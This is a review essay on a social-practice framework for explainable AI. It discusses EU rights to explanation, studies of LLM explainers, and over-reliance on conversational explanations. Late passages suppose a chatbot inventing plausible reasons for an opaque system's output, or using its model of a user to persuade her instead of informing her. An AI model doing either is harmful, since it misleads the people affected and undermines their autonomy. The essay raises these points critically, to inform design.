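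The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement. The judges agree with Rohlfing and colleagues that a complete description is not in itself an explanation. But they also held that the information is mainly meant to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. The firm must therefore also explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it had sent her.

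An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the firm told her. The Court of Justice of the EU did not adopt the expert's proposal. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

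The differences the company chooses to mention determine whether such an account helps a person to object. The expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data involved. Suppose CK would have passed with either a higher income or a different address. Knowing about the income would help her with her next application, while knowing about the address would give her a reason to complain about this one. A system adapted to the goal of getting a phone contract would favour factors she can change, as in the bank-loan scenario, but the grounds for a challenge often lie in factors she cannot change or should not have to.

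The objection therefore succeeds against explanations fitted only to the purpose a person already has. Designers could answer it by having the explainer always aim to convey the grounds for a challenge, while leaving the rest open to negotiation. The framework allows this, but it would have to give up the idea that the explanandum (what is to be explained) emerges entirely from the exchange.

Some information may never reach the explainee. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the explainee may see. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access when a trade secret was involved.

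The job-seeker might have no claim under these GDPR rules, since she is free to turn the recommendation down. If a caseworker relied on the system to refuse her a training place, Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* could apply. It covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes them, when they significantly affect someone who believes they have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She could then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

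It is unclear whether people can already use this right. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the 2026 amendments postponed only particular duties and categories of system. However, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a guide by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk.

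The GDPR may also change. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) warns that a pending proposal would replace the restriction on automated decisions with a conditional permission, and would let companies refuse, delay or charge for some access requests, the route CK used. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the changes were still proposals in late November.

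## Citations, tests and criticism

"Explanation as a Social Practice" had 99 citations by April 2026 in OpenAlex, an open index of academic publications. Annual citations rose from 5 in 2021 to 8 in 2022, 11 in 2023, 25 in 2024 and 31 in 2025, with another 19 in the first months of 2026. Other indexes give different totals because they cover different publications.

The citation total doesn't show how far the idea has spread beyond the people who proposed it. Four citing papers from 2022 to 2025 suggest that those people still do a good deal of the follow-up work, though four papers are too few to estimate a proportion. Three of them, a collection of dialogues, an interview study and a chatbot experiment, each have at least one of the original 20 authors. The fourth comes from Amsterdam, but it tries to explain an AI method that Axel-Cyrille Ngonga Ngomo, another of the 20, helped develop.

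### A dialogue corpus and a design aim

Some researchers draw categories from the paper. For *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (2022), Wachsmuth and Alshomary wanted data from which AI systems could learn how people explain things in conversation. They took 65 dialogues from a *Wired* magazine video series in which an expert explains one topic in turn to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a colleague. Starting from the 2021 framework, they listed ten "explanation moves", such as testing prior knowledge, signalling non-understanding and giving feedback. Five annotators then labelled all 1,550 turns.

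Several of these moves are forms of monitoring that a program can count. The annotators agreed only moderately on which move a turn contained (0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so even people find some of the signals ambiguous. The experts also dominated the conversations, speaking about twice as many words per turn as the explainees. The main topic came up in 38% of the experts' turns and 17% of the explainees'. The format encourages this because the producers chose the topic and appointed the expert. The corpus is therefore better evidence of how people check understanding than of how they decide what needs explaining.

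In *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, Kalo and Guha (2025) cite the paper for the design aim of building explanations together with the user. They work with data provenance, the record of which sources and processing steps led to a result. Such records are usually too detailed for a user to read, so they propose a chatbot that works with the user to find the relevant part. Their prototype explains how a system learned to describe a category from examples. For "Oscar-winning actor", the examples included Meryl Streep as a member and Keanu Reeves as a non-member.

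The evaluation used language models instead of people. Models played six types of user, such as a business strategist and a curious citizen, and another model graded the conversations from 1 to 5. The chatbot scored between 4.2 and 5.0 for correctness but only 3.2 to 4.0 for engagement. In Kalo and Guha's sample conversation, the chatbot answers each of the simulated user's three questions without checking whether the user has understood. This is a useful way to search a record, but it involves little co-construction in the 2021 paper's sense.

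### A test with a large language model

*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver et al., 2025) is the closest test of the framework so far. It examined whether a general-purpose chatbot would explain better if it was told to monitor and scaffold. Five of its 12 authors also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

The researchers recruited 300 people online and assigned each one a topic: the board game Quarto, the formation of black holes or the human sleep cycle. Participants then chatted for up to 15 minutes with Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model released in 2024. For one group, the model was instructed in a single sentence to act as an explainer. For the other, the instructions also defined monitoring and scaffolding and told the model to use both without mentioning them. After the researchers removed people who had not talked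 about their assigned topic, 277 remained.

With the detailed instructions, the model's replies averaged 12.0 sentences instead of 17.8, and participants sent 9.3 messages instead of 8.2 and stayed about a minute longer. All three differences were statistically significant. Participants also contributed more information of their own and rated the model as more co-constructive (4.1 out of 5, against 3.7).

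They did not learn measurably more. After the chat, participants judged 14 statements about the topic as correct or incorrect, which tested comprehension, and answered five multiple-choice questions about practical situations, which tested enabledness. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Topic | Comprehension, plain instructions | Comprehension, detailed instructions | Enabledness, plain instructions | Enabledness, detailed instructions |
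|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarto | 73.3% | 73.9% | 59.6% | 66.1% |
| Sleep | 75.7% | 74.5% | 65.1% | 68.7% |
| Black holes | 76.2% | 75.2% | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| All topics | 75.1% | 74.6% | 67.0% | 69.5% |

None of the differences between the two sets of instructions is significant. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the true effect of the detailed instructions on comprehension is probably between four percentage points worse and three points better. For enabledness, the range is about three points worse to eight points better, so a modest practical benefit remains possible.

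Participants' own impressions did not match these results well. With the detailed instructions, people who learned about Quarto rated their understanding significantly higher than the other group (4.0 versus 3.8), but the two groups' comprehension scores were almost the same.

Fichtel and colleagues think the detailed instructions helped some people, even though the averages don't show it. With these instructions, more participants scored very high on comprehension and fewer scored in the middle. But more also scored very low, and the spread hardly changed (a standard deviation of 16.6 points instead of 15.6). They also found that participants who explained more themselves tended to understand more. The correlation is weak, and people who already understand a topic find it easier to explain.

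A more convincing defence of the framework is that the model followed only half of its instructions. It asked more questions but adapted erratically to the answers. In 14 conversations where a participant signalled confusion, the researchers compared the difficulty of the model's language before and after the signal. The language became about 15% easier in conversations about sleep and 14% easier in those about black holes, but 38% harder in those about Quarto. In one Quarto conversation, the model went on to ask about strategy, and the participant had to excuse themselves before asking about a rule that was still unclear. The experiment therefore shows that describing co-construction to this model was not enough to produce it. It is weaker evidence of what a system that really adapted would achieve, and it cannot show how a current model would respond to the same instructions, because models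 have improved a great deal since 2024.

The comparison was also demanding because people in the group with plain instructions could already ask whatever they liked. In the 2026 study of SNAPE-PM, the simpler version was also interactive, and the fully adaptive version did not significantly outperform it. Neither experiment settles whether a more detailed model of the user adds anything to ordinary interaction.

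Neither experiment tested the idea that explainer and explainee jointly settle what needs explaining. Fichtel and colleagues assigned the topics, told the model not to suggest any, and excluded participants who talked about something else. This made the scores comparable, but it also removed the conversations in which the subject of the explanation had changed most. The participants also weren't trying to understand an AI system's decision, which is what the framework was designed for.

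### What human explainers assume

Designing software to copy human explainers requires knowing what those explainers keep track of. Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024), in *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*, interviewed nine students before and after they explained the game Quarto to someone, and again while they watched a video of the explanation. The researchers distinguished the game's "architecture", such as its pieces and rules, from its "relevance", such as strategy and what the rules are for.

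The explainers began with vague assumptions about their partners and ended with firm ones. At first they mainly assumed that their partners knew about the architecture of games and were interested in relevance. Later they assumed that their partners knew about both and were interested in both. This fits the claim that a partner model changes during an explanation, but the evidence comes from only nine students explaining one game, and firm beliefs about a partner may still be wrong.

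The explainers also often stopped while they still thought their partner had knowledge gaps. Under the 2021 paper's formal model, they would have continued, so they evidently had another rule for when an explanation was good enough. They may have lowered the goal, run out of patience or decided that their partner could learn the rest by playing. A designer would need to know which, because a system that keeps explaining until it detects no gaps could be exhausting to use.

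### The objection that interaction cannot repair explainable AI

Some critics reject the larger project the framework belongs to. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) criticize post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a complex model has been trained, usually by approximating the model. They criticize such explanations in general, not the 2021 paper in particular, but they do consider whether adding interaction would help.

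They think it would not. They argue that if an explanation completely and faithfully matches what the model computes, people can understand the model directly and never needed a separate explanation. If it does not match, it misrepresents the model, and discussing it with users or experts only makes a false account seem authoritative. They add that each exchange brings in another layer of interpretation, which may hide the original error.

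The dilemma is too strict, because an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. If the system tells the job-seeker that it compared her with similar clients, it leaves out almost everything about the calculation, but the explanation can still be true and may be what she needs to ask a better question. Rohlfing et al. had already rejected completeness as the standard for an explanation.

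Faithfulness is a more serious problem for the framework, which describes how an explainer should present its understanding of the explanandum but assumes that this understanding is correct. A driving instructor knows what the brake does, but a chatbot attached to an opaque recommendation system may have only an approximation to work from, or may invent a plausible reason. It could then monitor the job-seeker, adapt to every sign of confusion and lead her to a clear understanding of something false. Nothing in the conversation would reveal the error, since the explanation would appear to have succeeded. Co-construction therefore needs a separate check on whether the explainer's information about the AI system is true.

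Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts test and certify an AI system's outputs instead. Users could then rely on the system as patients rely on a prescription without knowing how the drug works. This approach suits a medical prediction that doctors can later compare with the outcome. It helps the job-seeker less, because she may accept that the system is competent and still want to know whether the advice serves her or the group. CK, the Austrian woman refused a phone contract, would also not have learned from a certificate for the whole system why an apparently good credit rating had counted against her.

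The two sides agree more than the title *Beyond Explainable AI* suggests. The paper describes Hoffman's analysis of 34 explanation systems, which found that interactive adaptation helped users most in making sense of an AI system but was the least used approach. Afroogh and colleagues also recommend continuous dialogue between people and AI, in which each builds a model of how the other reasons. They want experts to use that dialogue to verify results, whereas Rohlfing et al. want it to help the person the result affects.

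### Conversation and over-reliance

Experiments on conversational XAI, in which users ask a chatbot about a model's predictions, raise a different worry, that people may come to trust a system more without getting better at noticing its mistakes. These experiments test conversational interfaces, not the 2021 framework, but any co-constructive system would face the same problem.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided each case alone, and could change their answer after seeing advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice. Each of the other four groups could also explore explanations, through either a dashboard, a scripted chatbot, a scripted chatbot that referred to the factors the participant had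 named as important, or a chatbot based on GPT-4.

When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, those without explanations kept their correct answer 57% of the time on average. This fell to 29% with the dashboard, 23% and 26% with the two scripted chatbots, and 11% with the GPT-4 chatbot. All four groups did significantly worse than the group without explanations, and the GPT-4 group also did significantly worse than the dashboard group.

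Explanations also helped participants correct mistakes. When the AI was right and the participant had been wrong, people with the basic scripted chatbot switched to the correct answer 60% of the time, compared with 35% for people without explanations. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

According to the paper's abstract, the conversational interface improved understanding, but the paper's tests found no significant advantage over the dashboard. The GPT-4 group was significantly worse than the other groups given explanations at identifying the factors that influenced the AI. He and his colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a fluent account makes people think they understand more than they do. The Quarto players who felt better informed without scoring higher fit this suspicion.

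Defenders of the framework can reply that none of these chatbots monitored understanding. But one version did adapt to the individual by referring to participants' own criteria, and it did not significantly improve trust or appropriate reliance compared with the basic scripted version. Adapting to what someone considers important is evidently not enough to help them spot bad advice.

Conversation does not always lead people to follow a faulty model. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, a pilot study with 42 participants, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a model on too little data so that it would make systematic errors when predicting bicycle rentals. All participants saw charts of how each factor affected the prediction. Half could also question a chatbot, and the rest had a fixed list of questions and answers. Both groups practised with this help and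 then made new predictions without it.

Participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model, so they had learned to correct some of its errors. The chatbot group did no better than the group with the fixed list. Participants made only modest use of either kind of help, and with so few people the study could easily have missed a small difference. Kruschel and colleagues had warned everyone that the model was imperfect and shown them the right answer after each practice prediction. Those two measures may have done more to keep people critical of the model than the explanations did.

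### Explaining or persuading

He and colleagues describe their interfaces as persuasive technology. A co-constructive system could also be described that way, because the 2021 paper's formal model doesn't require the explainer's goal to be true or in the explainee's interest. If an employment agency changed the goal from "she knows she can turn the recommendation down" to "she believes this is her best option", the system could monitor and scaffold exactly as before.

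A good partner model would make this more effective. Suppose the system has inferred that the job-seeker worries about money and tires of long answers. It could use this inference to explain the costs first and briefly, or to mention a grant just as she begins to doubt the recommendation. She might find the two conversations equally attentive. In both, she could be satisfied, feel that she had understood, and even rate the system as highly co-constructive.

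The framework's commitment to autonomy counts against the second use, but designers need a way to detect it, such as testing the system on cases where its advice is wrong. A good explanation should help people reject bad advice, whereas people who have merely been persuaded will follow it. All the explanation interfaces in the loan experiment failed by this standard. He and his colleagues propose that the conversation itself should show how trustworthy each piece of advice is and draw attention to the system's weaknesses. In the framework's terms, the explainer's goal would then include giving reasons to doubt the recommendation.

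### The authors' later revisions

The research centre TRR 318 entered its second funding phase in January 2026, and its members have restated the approach as "social XAI". *Social Explainable AI* (Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, 2026) defines this by three characteristics of social interaction: patternedness, incrementality and multimodality. Two of the book's five editors, Katharina Rohlfing and Kirsten Thommes, co-wrote the 2021 paper, and a third, Brian Lim, also signed *Beyond Explainable AI*.

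Patternedness corresponds to the macrolevel, and incrementality to the step-by-step work of monitoring and scaffolding. Multimodality, the use of several channels such as speech, gesture and images, has gained most in importance. In 2021, gestures and other nonverbal signals were mainly something for the explainer to monitor, but they are now part of the definition. The chatbot experiment gives one reason to include them, since Fichtel and colleagues think that many signs of confusion were lost to the model because people could only type. The Lego experiment is a reason for caution, because seeing a partner's face made no measurable difference.

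All three characteristics concern the form of an interaction. A skilled sales pitch also follows familiar patterns, adapts step by step and combines words with gestures and pictures, so a system could have all three characteristics and still persuade its user instead of explaining.
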